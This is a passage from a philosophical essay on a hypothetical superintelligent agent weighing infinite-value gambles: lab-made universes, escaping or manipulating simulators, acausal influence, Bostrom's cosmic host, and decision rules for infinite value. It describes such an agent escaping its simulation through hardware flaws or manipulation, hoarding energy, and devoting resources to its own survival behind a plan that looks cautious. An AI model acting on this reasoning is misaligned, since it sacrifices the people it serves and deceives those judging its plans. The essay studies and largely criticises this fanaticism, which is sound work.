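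In one simple model the probability is e^(-4π²C/λ), where λ measures how strongly the field interacts with itself and C is a constant of roughly 1. If C is exactly 1, the probability is about 1 in 10^17 for λ = 1 and about 1 in 10^1,700 for λ = 0.01.

These fluctuations happen spontaneously in empty space, but a laboratory can make them more frequent by heating a region. With λ = 1, Linde's formula for the best case gives a probability of about 1 in 20,000, but the laboratory would have to approach the Planck temperature of about 10^32 kelvin. Linde also warns that a bubble that starts to inflate early may push away the fluctuations it still needs, in which case these figures are only upper limits.

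The estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10^(43 trillion), mostly because nobody knows which fields exist and how strongly they interact. An agent's overall estimate would depend almost entirely on how much credence it gave to the most favorable models, so that credence is the number to check in its plan.

### Monopoles and negative energy

A magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole, might make tunnelling unnecessary. In a model that Nobuyuki Sakai and colleagues published in 2006, the inside of a monopole is a small, stable region of false vacuum. A shell of matter falls onto the monopole, and if the monopole's mass then exceeds its magnetic charge (in suitable units), the inside begins to inflate. The new universe still has a singularity in its past, but McCabe explains in *How to create a universe* that this singularity lies in the experimenter's future,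 because a magnetically charged black hole has a different structure from an uncharged one. The experimenter therefore doesn't need to start with a singularity.

Another idea is to merge two monopoles, each too weakly charged to inflate alone. Ansoldi and Guendelman (2006), in *Child Universes in the Laboratory*, note that the analysis of this collision is mostly qualitative. They also want physicists to check whether Sakai's starting monopole is stable in general, and to work out how to handle the singularity in the new universe's past.

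Nobody has found a monopole. *From Black Holes to Baby Universes* (Ansoldi, Merali and Guendelman, 2018) reports a claim that accelerators planned for the coming decades might reach the energies needed to make a universe, but only if gravity is stronger at very short distances, as it is in some versions of string theory. An agent with the resources of whole galaxies could probably overcome a shortage of energy, but it could not use a method that needs a monopole if monopoles cannot exist.

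Garriga and colleagues call all the tunnelling methods "doomed to failure" and hope instead to use negative energy, which would make Farhi and Guth's proof inapplicable. Under the known limits, negative energy would not last long enough to make a universe unless inflation happens at the Planck scale. But physicists have established those limits only for fields that do not interact, and the negative energy between two metal plates seems to last indefinitely.

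### Contact and control

Linde could find almost no use for a new universe. Its maker could not extract energy from it, because that would violate conservation of energy. No one could enter it either, because it is microscopic and extremely dense at first and then separates from ours. In Sakai's model, the experimenter could see the inflating region only by entering the black hole.

Black holes should slowly evaporate by giving off Hawking radiation, and Ansoldi and colleagues mention that one containing a new universe might do so at a different rate from an ordinary one. The maker might learn from this that a universe exists, but not whether anyone lives there or how they fare.

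Sending a message is also difficult. Linde points out that inflation would stretch any inscription so much that the inhabitants would "live in a corner of one letter". Garriga and colleagues consider sending a container instead. It must be smaller than the horizon of the inflating region, or the expansion will tear it apart. That size limits it to about 1/(12H²) units of information. The table below applies their formulas to three expansion rates.

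| Expansion rate H (Planck units) | Chance of success per attempt | Most a container could hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Planck scale) | No longer tiny | Less than one bit |
| 10^-4 | 1 in 10^(43 million) | About one book |
| 10^-7 (grand unification) | 1 in 10^(43 trillion) | About 1% of the Library of Congress |

By these formulas, a universe that is reasonably easy to make is one into which the maker can send nothing.

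A maker might instead choose the new universe's laws of physics. Linde suggests that a maker could do this by setting the right temperature, pressure and fields, and could even encode a message in the laws. This works only if inflation starts at low energy, because in the models Linde favors, inflation that starts at high enough energy never ends and produces regions with every possible set of laws. Garriga and colleagues doubt that a maker could control the laws at all.

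The most ambitious option is to send a machine that rebuilds the maker's civilization in the new universe, so that the new civilization can send out machines of its own. If each mission succeeds with probability p and each civilization launches more than 1/p missions on average, the chain has some chance of never ending. This would let an agent fill the new universes with lives of its own choosing, at least at first. But only finitely many different messages fit in a container, and Garriga and colleagues expect the one that produces the most successful missions to become dominant, though it may not make anyone's life good.

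### What more galaxies would buy

In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding considers making universes much more plausible than keeping a civilization going forever, because a civilization faces some risk of extinction every year, and over enough years extinction becomes practically certain. But as with the alarm clock, the risk might fall fast enough to leave some chance of lasting forever. With yearly risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, that chance is 50%. Even then, the civilization would have to survive every year, whereas making a universe has to succeed only once.

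Extra galaxies would allow more attempts, but they may add little to the chance of success. If the agent's 4 billion galaxies are each about as massive as the Milky Way and each attempt uses 10 kilograms, it can make about 10^51 attempts. If the grand-unification estimate is right, that removes only 51 of the 43 trillion zeros in the odds against success. If monopoles work, the first galaxy would probably be enough. The last few galaxies make a noticeable difference only if the chance per attempt happens to be around 1 in 10^51. The one-in-a-trillion figure in the worked case could reflect the chance that some easy method exists, but then the curve should level off early.

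However, unless the radiation test works, the agent never learns whether it has succeeded. It might stop if it could confirm a success, but otherwise it will always have some doubt, which each further attempt slightly reduces. If any increase in the chance of infinite value outranks all finite goods, that is enough reason to use even the last galaxy on another attempt.

Every galaxy would clearly count under one hypothesis. Garriga and colleagues discuss a proposal that space has a maximum curvature, in which case every black hole would contain a new universe. An agent could then make universes just by turning its matter into black holes. Stars have been making black holes for billions of years, so new universes would then already exist without the agent's help.

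### Suffering in the new universes

A new universe has infinite value only if it contains infinitely many lives. It would if its inflation were eternal, meaning that inflation always continues somewhere and keeps producing regions like ours. Aguirre reports that inflation seems to be eternal in most models with a single field but is not eternal in some models with two. The physicist Neil Turok has objected that the calculations behind eternal inflation "break every known principle in theoretical physics". Aguirre thinks this objection affects only one version of the theory.

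Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, argues that eternal inflation is what makes creating new universes terrible. Hognotes' *Worlds of Suffering* (2008), an interview with Tomasik under the name Alan Dawrst, touches on the danger, and Reducing Suffering's *Lab Universes* sets out the argument. Random quantum events during inflation determine how each new region begins, so anything with some fixed chance of happening in a region, including torture and the Holocaust, will happen in infinitely many of them. Beyond eternal inflation, the argument needs only the assumption that a random region has some chance of containing suffering.

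The same reasoning guarantees infinitely many happy lives. An aggregative agent would therefore have to subtract one infinity from another, which is undefined in ordinary arithmetic. The worked case avoided this by assuming that the scheme carries no risk of infinite harm, but here infinite harm is practically certain if the scheme succeeds. The subtraction might still have an answer in a richer number system like Ord's, and whether that answer is positive or negative would depend on whether a typical region holds more good than bad.

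Vinding suspects that a universe like ours holds more bad than good, even if happiness and suffering count equally. Civilizations may be rare and short-lived, so most beings that can feel may be wild animals, and most of those starve or get eaten soon after birth. But a single civilization that supported 10^40 good lives, as the agent in the worked case could, might outweigh the animals of a vast number of planets. The balance depends on how often civilizations grow that large and how well they treat their members, and the agent would have only one universe to learn from.

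Eduardo Guendelman, one of the physicists behind the proposal, compares making a universe to having a child, who will also experience both pain and joy. The comparison is weak in the most important respects because, unlike a parent, a maker of universes would know in advance that some of the inhabitants will be tortured, and would lose contact at once and be unable to look after them.

The researcher Carl Shulman replies to Tomasik that infinitely many universes probably exist anyway, so making more might change nothing. If so, the agent's reason for making them and Tomasik's reason for stopping it both fail.

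Some people would object even if every new universe were worth having. Li and Saad argue in *The Multiverse Theodicy Meets Population Ethics* that if adding such universes always makes the world better, a version of the mere addition paradox follows. The original paradox starts by adding people whose lives are barely worth living, which seems harmless, and proceeds by apparent improvements to the conclusion that an enormous population of such people is better than a smaller, very happy one. An aggregative agent accepts that conclusion, but many of the people it acts for would not. When Tomasik asked about 100 people online whether they favored creating laboratory universes, 37 said yes and 62 said no.

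## Leaving a simulation or influencing a larger universe

An agent could try to reach a bigger universe that already exists instead of making a new one. If our universe is a computer simulation, the computer is in another universe, whose physics might allow endless lives even if ours does not. The agent would need a way to leave the simulation, or at least to affect what happens outside it.

### The simulation argument

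Nick Bostrom set out the simulation argument in 2003. If advanced civilizations run a great many computer simulations of people with experiences like ours, simulated people will far outnumber everyone else, and people who cannot tell which group they belong to should conclude that they are probably in a simulation. So either such simulations are rare, or we probably live in one. In *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith defends a version that does not rely on claims about how much computing power future civilizations will have.

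Physicists often object that simulating our world would take too much energy. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* describes calculations by the astrophysicist Franco Vazza, who found that simulating just the Earth in full detail would require turning a cluster of stars into energy. Bostrom had already answered that a simulation only has to keep its inhabitants from noticing anything odd, so it could leave out details such as the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior. Vazza's calculations also apply only if the computer's universe has physics like ours. An agent seeking infinite value is hoping for different physics outside, so this objection barely affects its plan.

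Schwarz, in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, makes a better objection. The argument relies on scientific findings about brains and computers, but if we live in a simulation, our scientific methods may not reveal what the world is really like. The conclusion therefore undermines the premises. Schwarz compares the simulation hypothesis to the idea that everything will turn into plum jam tomorrow. Both fit all our evidence, and both deserve negligible credence. That is a good reason for a person to stop worrying about the simulation hypothesis, but a negligible credence can still be above zero, and the agent in the worked case acts on a chance of one in a trillion.

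### Dai's proposal

Wei Dai's *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) proposes that a superintelligence look for universes much richer than ours. Bostrom had mainly considered advanced civilizations that live in a universe like the one we see and simulate their own ancestors. Dai starts from Max Tegmark's mathematical universe hypothesis, which holds that every mathematical structure exists. If that is true, many universes probably contain simulations of ours, and some of them may allow infinite computation. A superintelligence descended from humanity would spend some of our universe's resources reasoning about and searching for these universes. It would then work out which actions in our universe would do the most good in them.

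Dai suggests several ways a superintelligence could get out of a simulation. It could exploit a flaw in the hardware or software that runs the simulation. This might work even if nobody built the simulation on purpose, since a very large universe could happen to contain one. It could also exploit a flaw in the simulators' psychology. Or the simulators might release it out of altruism or for reasons of their own, such as wanting someone to talk to.

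Dai also describes a way to influence a universe that isn't simulating ours. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop, which no ordinary computer can do for every program. If every mathematical structure exists, some universes contain halting oracles. Suppose someone in one of them asks an oracle whether a certain program would stop. The program would simulate our universe and stop if the agent ever built a particular machine. The answer depends on whether the agent builds the machine, so the agent's choice affects that universe even though nobody ever runs the program. The agent would have the same kind of influence on a universe whose inhabitants could predict its choices by reasoning alone.

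Researchers disagree about whether any computer could simulate our universe. In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2025) assumes the physical Church–Turing thesis, roughly that an ordinary computer could calculate any physical process, and proves from it that we could be in a simulation, even one we are running ourselves. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) argues that a complete theory of physics must include truths that no algorithm can derive, and that our universe therefore cannot be a simulation. That argument concerns ordinary computers and may not cover a universe with halting oracles.

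### Causal and acausal influence

Carlsmith distinguishes causal from acausal ways of affecting infinitely many people. Causal influence works through a chain of causes and effects, as when an agent escapes from a simulation into the universe outside it. Carlsmith thinks infinite causal influence would probably require new physics, and that living in a simulation would make such influence more plausible.

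Acausal influence is compatible with mainstream physics but requires a less standard theory of choice. Carlsmith imagines someone choosing between donating $5,000, which would save a life, and taking a family vacation. An infinite universe may contain infinitely many people almost exactly like this person, facing almost the same choice. The person cannot causally affect them, but the person's decision is strong evidence about theirs. Causal decision theory ignores this because it counts only what an act causes. Evidential decision theory recommends whichever act would be the best news, so it counts donating as saving infinitely many lives and giving up infinitely many vacations. Functional decision theory, which treats a choice as the output of a procedure that others may share, would plausibly do something similar.

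| Route | Decision theories that count it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw in the computer | All three | The computer has a flaw that the agent can reach from inside |
| Persuading or manipulating simulators | All three | Someone runs the simulation, and the agent can guess their motives |
| Changing a halting oracle's answers | Evidential and functional | Such universes exist, and someone there asks the right questions |
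| Choosing in step with distant agents | Evidential, probably functional | The universe is infinite and contains agents who decide alike |

In the essay *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith calls acausal influence the most plausible way of doing infinite good, leaving simulations aside. He describes making new universes only as "hard to totally rule out."

Acausal influence could remove the agent's reason to gamble. Suppose infinitely many agents face the worked case and all choose alike. If they divert nothing, infinitely many good lives follow for certain. If they divert everything, and success depends on laws of physics they share, there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the scheme works for all of them, and otherwise they all end up with nothing. An agent that counts acausal influence can therefore get infinite value just by looking after people. But if it treats all infinities as equal,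 it will be indifferent between diverting nothing and diverting 99%, since the remaining 1% would still support infinitely many people across all the agents. Carlsmith doubts that acausal reasoning would leave ordinary priorities unchanged, because the agent's choices might also correlate with those of beings very unlike it.

### Searching without feedback

Dai admits that the proposal depends on philosophical questions that experiments seem unable to settle. The superintelligence might overlook its influence on larger universes, miscalculate the value of using it, misjudge the worth of the strange beings there, or choose a poor method. Any of these errors could waste a "more-than-astronomical" amount of value, so Dai wants AI systems to be good at philosophy as well as aligned with human values.

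The agent would probably know if it had escaped, but a failed search would look the same whether the exit was hard to find or did not exist. The agent would therefore never get a clear signal to stop, and the longer it searched, the fewer resources it would have left for finite goods.

Most of Dai's ways out also depend on what the simulators are like. Schwarz questions whether anyone can assume anything about their aims, or even that they exist, since the computer might have formed through random fluctuations of matter. The agent's best evidence about the simulators is the world they are running, and all the suffering in it does not suggest that they are especially kind.

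### How simulators might respond

If simulators exist, trying to escape could be dangerous. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) argues that simulators have limited computing power and will end a simulation once it has served its purpose. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (2020) points out that experiments on physics at the smallest scales could force simulators to use more computing power on our surroundings. An agent looking for flaws in the simulation would presumably run many of these experiments. Carlsmith mentions a suggestion that even research into whether we live in a simulation might lead the simulators to turn it off.

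The worked case leaves out this risk. It assumes that a failed attempt loses only the diverted galaxies, but a shutdown would also kill everyone in the others. If the agent diverts 1% of its galaxies and its attempt has a 5% chance of causing a shutdown, the expected loss of life from the shutdown is about five times the loss from the diversion. This comparison would not deter an agent that gives infinite value lexical priority, but such an agent should still worry that a clumsy attempt could end its chances of making a better one.

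However, the agent may have less to lose if it is in a simulation. Carlsmith notes that simulating a highly populated future would take a lot of computing power, so simulators may be unlikely to let one happen. The 10^40 good lives are therefore probably available mainly if our universe is not a simulation, in which case the agent would be giving them up to look for an exit that doesn't exist.

As with endless computation and new universes, it is unclear why success would take billions of galaxies. Carlsmith, following a suggestion by Nick Beckstead, doubts that the chance of success in projects like breaking out of a simulation grows in proportion to the resources spent. Carlsmith guesses that someone focused on infinite value might not trade one guaranteed galaxy for a 0.00001% chance of a billion, although the gamble would yield 100 galaxies on average.

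### Dai's answer to the charge of Pascal's mugging

Asked whether the proposal is a form of Pascal's mugging, Dai replies "I'm not sure." A solution to Pascal's mugging might also show that we shouldn't try to leave a simulation, but Dai thinks the two cases are not similar enough to make this very likely. Dai adds that the proposal is only for humanity to get into a position where it can work out the right thing to do, which is not equivalent to paying the mugger.

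This is a good defense of studying the question, but it does not justify spending the galaxies if an agent has finished studying and still puts the chance of success at one in a trillion.

Others who advise waiting have the same problem, because a superintelligent agent could claim that it already has the wisdom they want to wait for. One reader writes in a review of Dai's essay that people with 21st-century brains should not try to affect other universes on a large scale and should leave that to a "literal galaxy brain" that is confident in its philosophy. Carlsmith would be nervous about anyone who quit a job preventing pandemics to help break us out of a simulation, and would also leave such projects to a wiser civilization.

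### The cosmic host

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) gives a reason for restraint that would apply even to a superintelligence. The cosmic host is the being or beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale, which might be simulators, advanced civilizations elsewhere in an infinite universe, or gods. Bostrom thinks that a host probably exists and that its members may share norms, perhaps because advanced minds come to want similar things or because they coordinate by predicting one another's choices.

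A newly created superintelligence would have a prudential reason to respect these norms, since the host might treat it better or worse depending on how it behaves. It might also have moral reasons. Bostrom compares the superintelligence to a guest who follows house rules, or a train passenger who leaves the window open because everyone else in the compartment wants it open. The host might also know more about morality than we do.

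The argument mostly favors restraint. Hacking the simulators' computer or manipulating them would not suit a guest. Bostrom warns that a "hard maximizing mindset" might be wrong, and that newcomers do not get to decide for themselves how much influence they deserve. A superintelligence fully aligned with the host would even shut itself down if it concluded that the host wanted it gone. But a newcomer could still have influence through cooperation, by trading with members of the host, helping end conflicts among them, and perhaps having some say in what the norms should be. On this view, asking simulators for help might be acceptable.

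Bostrom also suggests that the host may prefer newcomers with modest appetites. He notes that most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100 galaxies. A host that prefers modest newcomers would not want an agent that stakes 4 billion galaxies on a one-in-a-trillion chance.

An aggregative agent might not care about any of this. Bostrom concedes that, insofar as the reasons for respecting the host are moral, a superintelligence may need moral motives to act on them. An agent that only adds up good lives would treat the host's disapproval as a drawback to be weighed, and would defy the host whenever that seemed more likely to produce infinite value.

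The 2026 post *what can we say about the cosmic host* summarizes a longer critique of Bostrom's argument. The critic points out that the argument assumes advanced beings are rational, can coordinate across vast distances, and have stable preferences about the whole cosmos. It also assumes that those preferences give us reasons to act and that a superintelligence can discover them. The critic doubts that very different minds would all reason alike, and thinks that many advanced civilizations may not want to influence anyone. Some might hide, or hibernate until the universe is colder.

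The critic also distinguishes norms from domination, in which a rule holds only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no effort. The critique largely leaves out simulators, but they seem able to dominate in this way. An agent would have good reason to fear them, but not the moral reason to obey that a norm among equals might provide.

Today's AI systems would not reliably defer to a host either. The critic gave several language models written principles that assumed either a 10% or a 90% chance that a cosmic host exists, then asked them about moral dilemmas. Answers differed between model families, and many stayed centered on human concerns under both versions.

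These criticisms weaken the argument for restraint but do little to support an escape attempt. If nobody can tell what simulators want, the agent knows neither how to respect their wishes nor how to win them over. The critic's list of norms that many civilizations might share also includes a preference for reversible choices, and the agent could not recover the galaxies it spent on an escape attempt.

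## How much the agent would divert

How much the agent would spend on these schemes depends on how it weighs an infinite prize against a finite one. If one prize is infinite, every plan has the same expected value, so the agent needs a further rule to choose between them. Most of the rules philosophers have proposed lead it to divert everything in the worked case.

### Why every act ties

Pascal argued that betting on God has infinite expected value, because the prize is infinite and the chance of winning is above zero, while betting against God has only finite expected value. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, grants all of Pascal's premises and shows that it still doesn't follow that rationality requires betting on God. Suppose someone uses a mixed strategy, such as tossing a coin and betting on God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so this plan has the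 same expected value as betting on God outright. The same goes for betting on God only if a die lands on six, or only if next week's lottery ticket wins.

Hájek then points out that every act is a mixed strategy of sorts. Someone who ignores the question and has a beer still has some chance of ending up a believer, so having a beer has infinite expected value too, as does practicing devil worship.

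The agent in the worked case has the same problem. If it diverts nothing, there is still some chance that it will change its mind in a billion years, or that the people it looks after will find a way to live forever. Diverting nothing, diverting 1%, diverting everything and even destroying half the galaxies therefore all have infinite expected value, so the infinite expected value of the agent's plan is no reason to prefer it to the others.

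George Schlesinger proposed breaking ties in Pascal's wager by choosing, among acts with infinite expected value, the one most likely to win the prize. Hájek finds this plausible but notes that Pascal never says it. Hájek thinks a proper repair must make a smaller chance of the prize worth less than a larger one, and must still let the infinite prize outweigh every finite consideration, because otherwise the argument is no longer Pascal's.

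### Infinitarian paralysis

An agent that thinks the universe may already be infinite also faces infinitarian paralysis, since no finite change it makes can alter an infinite total. Bostrom calls a world canonically infinite if it contains infinitely many good things and infinitely many bad things, each of at least some fixed size.

In a world that already has infinitely many happy people, even the agent's most ambitious plans make no difference to the total. If it creates a universe with infinitely many more, the total is still the same infinity. The existing people can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, then renumbered with only the even numbers. This leaves the odd numbers for the newcomers, so the enlarged population can be paired one-to-one with the original.

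A world with infinitely many people at +1 and infinitely many at −1 has no defined net value, because the total depends on the order in which they are added. If they are added in groups of two happy people and one unhappy person, the total grows forever, but in groups of one happy person and two unhappy people it falls forever, even though both methods count everyone exactly once.

This matters if the agent gives any positive probability to the world being infinite, because a sum with one undefined term is itself undefined. Switching from total to average happiness doesn't help, since no finite change moves the average of an infinite population.

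Bostrom considers having the agent count only the effects of its own acts. This works as long as the agent is certain that it can affect only finitely many lives. But nobody should be certain of that, and the agent in the worked example plans to affect infinitely many. Its calculation therefore fails if it assigns some chance to creating infinite good and infinite bad together.

### Comparing worlds piece by piece

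The agent can avoid infinite totals by comparing two worlds one part at a time. Suppose an immortal person enjoys two units of happiness every day in one world and one unit every day in another. Both totals are infinite, but the first world is better every day.

Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, call a general version of this idea Sum of Differences. For each location, which might be a person or a place and time, the method subtracts its value in the second world from its value in the first, then adds up the differences. If the total is positive whatever the order of addition, the first world is better. When an act changes only finitely many lives, all the other differences are zero. Saving one life in an infinite universe therefore counts as an improvement again, which removes the paralysis for ordinary acts.

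Tarsney and Wilkinson evaluate a risky choice by weighting each possible value at each location by how much the choice changes its probability, then adding up the results. In one of their examples, infinitely many people will have good lives if they exist, and a choice raises the probability that they exist from 50% to 51%. Each person adds a hundredth of the value of a good life, so the sum grows without limit and the choice is an improvement.

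In the worked case, raising the diversion from 99% to 100% increases the chance of endlessly many good lives by about 5 × 10^-15 but loses 10^38 lives for certain. Each possible life adds 5 × 10^-15 to the sum, so the gain overtakes the loss after about 2 × 10^52 lives and keeps growing. By the same reasoning, full diversion is better than any smaller share. Tarsney and Wilkinson likewise think that any sensible way of extending the addition of value to infinite worlds should let infinite improvements, however improbable, take precedence over finite ones.

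The method doesn't rank every pair of options. If a new universe would contain infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones, the sum of their values depends on the order of addition, so the method gives no ranking. Universes made by eternal inflation would contain infinitely many of both.

Fixing the order settles more comparisons, for example by comparing ever larger regions of space and time, as the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed. But the result then depends on where people are. Bostrom imagines a hotel with infinitely many rooms in which one guest in three is happy. If the guests swap rooms in the right way, two in every three rooms hold a happy guest, and by this method the world has improved although nobody feels any better. In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith describes an infinite row of happy planets that never interact. By this method, pulling the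 planets an inch closer together would outweigh creating any finite number of hellish worlds. Carlsmith still says that this approach is probably the best of those the essay surveys.

### Putting a number on endless lives

In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) return to adding up values but, like Ord, use a richer set of numbers. The surreal numbers, which the mathematician John Conway introduced in the 1970s, include the ordinary numbers and also infinite ones such as ω, which is larger than every ordinary number. The mixed strategies no longer tie because surreal numbers obey the usual rules of algebra, so ω + 1 is larger than ω, half of ω is smaller than ω, and ω − ω is zero.

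Hájek had considered this repair and objected that it isn't faithful to Pascal, who thought nothing could be better than salvation. An aggregative agent can ignore that objection because it thinks more good lives are always better.

If endless good lives are worth ω, the value of diverting a share x in the worked case is

10^-12·√x·ω + 10^40·(1−x).

The infinite part of the expected value grows with x, the share of resources the agent diverts to long shots. No finite loss can offset that growth, so the best choice is to divert everything (x = 1). The finite part matters only when two plans have the same chance of success.

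Surreal numbers also include infinitely small ones, and Chen and Rubio think that a person can reasonably hold a credence that small. An agent with a credence of 1/ω in a scheme would value it at about one life, since 1/ω times ω is 1, and would divert almost nothing to it. The agent would therefore divert everything only if it gave the scheme an ordinary probability, though that probability could be as low as 1 in 10^100.

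Some infinities are larger than others. In one of Chen and Rubio's examples, a 10% credence in a god with a larger infinite reward outweighs a 50% credence in a god with a smaller one. An agent that reasoned this way would give up its one-in-a-trillion chance of endless lives for a far smaller chance of a larger infinity, if it found a physical theory that allowed one.

### Bostrom's extended decision rule

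Bostrom's own proposal changes how the agent chooses and leaves the arithmetic alone. His extended decision rule has two steps:

1. For each available act, take the probability that the world will contain infinite good and at most finite bad, and subtract the probability that it will contain infinite bad and at most finite good. Choose the act for which this difference is largest.
2. If several acts tie, choose the one with the highest expected value on the assumption that the world is finite.

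The agent would give infinite goods lexical priority and use finite goods only to break ties. In defending Pascalian reasoning, Jackson and Rogers similarly conclude that finite consequences count only when the infinite ones balance.

The rule avoids paralysis. Suppose someone is choosing between feeding the starving and committing genocide, and neither act affects the chance of infinite good or bad. Their choice doesn't change the total if the world is infinite, but feeding the starving is better if the world is finite. They should therefore feed the starving, even if they are nearly certain that the world is infinite.

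In the worked case there is no risk of infinite harm, so the difference in step 1 is p(x) = 10^-12·√x. Since p(x) rises until x = 1, the agent diverts every galaxy and never reaches step 2. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the rest of the universe is finite would multiply p(x) by a thousandth for every plan, so the same plan would still be best.

Bostrom calls this the fanaticism problem. Under the rule, an act that raised the chance of infinite good by 0.00000000000001% would be right even if it destroyed a million human species. Diverting the last 1% of the agent's galaxies raises the chance by about 50 times as much. Bostrom also worries that the rule would make real people obsess over speculative infinite scenarios today.

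The size of the probability doesn't affect the result. If the agent found that it had overestimated its chances by a factor of 10^88, the rule would still require full diversion. Carlsmith makes the same complaint about anyone who gives infinite goods priority, saying that such a person ignores the odds and the costs after hearing the word "infinity".

The agent would divert everything if the curve kept rising, however slowly. If p(x) levelled off at x = 1%, every diversion of 1% or more would tie, and under step 2 the agent would divert 1% and leave the other 99% for people. Many schemes probably would level off early, but the agent can stop only if further galaxies add exactly nothing to its chances, which is hard to be sure of.

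Under the rule, the quality of the infinite good also makes no difference. Carlsmith, writing about a view very close to Bostrom's, imagines a single barely conscious, slightly happy lizard floating in space forever. Its total happiness is infinite, so under the rule it is worth as much as endless flourishing civilizations. An agent that followed the rule would make whatever kind of infinite good was easiest to achieve. The worked case is therefore generous in assuming that success means endless good lives, because one simple mind may be easier to keep going than a society.

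Infinite good with even slight drawbacks may not count at all. Carlsmith imagines infinitely many people in eternal bliss, each of whom once gets a speck of dust in the eye. The specks add up to infinite bad, so this world is outside the category that an agent following the rule would pursue. A new universe that contained infinite suffering would be excluded too, so an agent that followed the rule strictly would have no reason to make universes by eternal inflation. It would look for a scheme in which total suffering stayed finite.

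### When the prize is finite

The agent might decide that infinite value is impossible, or that infinite quantities are too confused to act on. Suppose success would instead bring V extra good lives, where V is finite. Ordinary expected value then works, and the expected number of lives is

U(x) = 10^40·(1−x) + 10^-12·√x·V.

Diverting a little more costs lives at a constant rate of 10^40 per unit of x. It gains expected lives at a rate of 10^-12·V/(2√x), which is very high at first and falls as x grows. The best diversion is where the two rates are equal:

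√x = V/(2 × 10^52), so x = (V/(2 × 10^52))².

If V is above 2 × 10^52, the formula gives a value greater than 1. Diverting even the last galaxy then gains more than it loses, so the agent diverts everything.

| Prize V (good lives) | Best diversion | Galaxies diverted | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^48 | 2.5 × 10^-9 | 10 | 1 in 2 × 10^16 |
| 10^50 | 2.5 × 10^-5 | 100,000 | 1 in 2 × 10^14 |
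| 10^51 | 0.25% | 10 million | 1 in 2 × 10^13 |
| 10^52 | 25% | 1 billion | 1 in 2 × 10^12 |
| 2 × 10^52 or more | 100% | 4 billion | 1 in 10^12 |

At V = 10^50, the agent gives up 2.5 × 10^35 certain lives for an expected gain of 5 × 10^35. At V = 10^52, the break-even point from the setup of the case, diverting everything is as good as diverting nothing, but diverting a quarter is better than either.

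The number of galaxies diverted rises with the square of the prize, V, so V needs to grow by a factor of only 20,000 to take it from ten galaxies to all 4 billion. An agent that overestimates V by a factor of ten could divert a hundred times too many. Many people would probably accept losing 100,000 galaxies, but the same agent with a slightly more optimistic theory would divert all of them.

Unlike the extended decision rule, the finite version responds to the odds. Cutting the maximum chance of success from one in a trillion to one in a quadrillion makes the optimal diversion a million times smaller, unless the prize is large enough to justify diverting everything anyway. At the lower chance, with V = 10^50, the agent would divert a tenth of one galaxy.

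In general, the agent diverts everything when a full attempt would yield, on average, at least twice the finite good it gives up. In a footnote, Bostrom raises the related question of whether the probability of a prize always falls at least as fast as the prize grows. If each tenfold increase in the prize only halves its probability, the expected yield grows fivefold each time, so some sufficiently large prize will always justify full diversion. A bounded utility function or probability discounting would prevent this, though both have drawbacks.

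### What the agent would buy first

Full diversion would look like research at first, not a gamble. Bostrom suggests that someone who follows the extended decision rule but knows little about infinite scenarios should make investigating them a top priority. Under that rule, even a small improvement in understanding is worth more than any finite good if it raises the chance of choosing the right scheme. Research also takes few resources. In the worked case, using 4,000 galaxies gains the agent a thousandth of the total available probability, and research that identified which scheme to attempt might gain far more.

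The agent can't wait for the results before collecting energy, because distant galaxies are moving out of reach. But it doesn't have to use the energy right away. Stars waste energy by shining into empty space, and computation takes less energy as the universe cools, so the agent might shut down the stars and store their fuel.

If the agent will never release its huge energy reserve, the people judging the plan lose the 10^40 good lives that need that energy, even if its research program is small. This is the part of the plan they can most easily misread, because a small research program and a huge reserve look cautious.

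The agent would also devote a lot of resources to its own survival. Tarsney and Wilkinson note that our descendants are more likely to one day build technologies with infinite effects if humanity survives this century. The same reasoning applies to an agent preparing an attempt, since its chance of success is p(x) multiplied by the chance that it lasts long enough to try. Raising that survival chance from 98% to 99% would be worth about as much as the last 80 million galaxies.

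The agent would make its attempt at infinite value only after doing the research, perhaps after billions of years. If the research went badly in the meantime, people would recover few of the diverted resources. An agent that gave infinite goods lexical priority would move those resources to another scheme, whereas an agent seeking a finite prize would use far fewer resources if its chances turned out to be a thousand times worse.

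### Sharing the budget between schemes

The agent can divide its galaxies among several schemes. Its total chance of success is highest when the last galaxy spent on each scheme adds the same probability, because otherwise the agent could raise that chance by moving a galaxy from one scheme to another.

Suppose each scheme has a square-root curve like the one in the worked case. With the whole budget, endless computation would have a chance of 1 in 10^12, leaving a simulation 1 in 10^13, and making a universe without infinite suffering 1 in 10^14. The chances are small enough to add together. Setting the last galaxy's contribution equal across the three gives each scheme a share in proportion to the square of its chance:

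- endless computation gets about 99% of the galaxies
- leaving a simulation gets about 1%, or 40 million
- making a universe gets about 0.01%, or 400,000

The split raises the total chance of infinite value by only half a percent compared with spending everything on endless computation. But under the extended decision rule, even a gain of half a percent of one in a trillion outranks any number of finite lives, so the agent would split its resources.

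Other curves lead to very different budgets. A scheme whose chance of success levels off early gets only the galaxies it needs, and the rest go to its competitors. A scheme that can't work below some minimum budget may get a large share or nothing. The schemes can also interfere with each other. If looking for a way out of a simulation might lead the simulators to shut the simulation down, the agent should probably try the other schemes first, or drop the search.

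If the agent uses surreal values, it weighs how good each outcome would be as well as how likely it is, whereas under Bostrom's rule only the probabilities count. With surreal values, a scheme whose success is worth 2ω gets the same share as one that is twice as likely to produce ω.

### Do the infinite possibilities cancel out?

Bostrom discusses two arguments that the extended decision rule is less radical than it seems. The first is that infinite possibilities cancel out. For every strange scenario in which some act leads to infinite good, one can imagine an equally likely scenario in which the same act leads to infinite bad. If so, the difference in step 1 is zero for every act, and the agent chooses in step 2 based on ordinary finite considerations.

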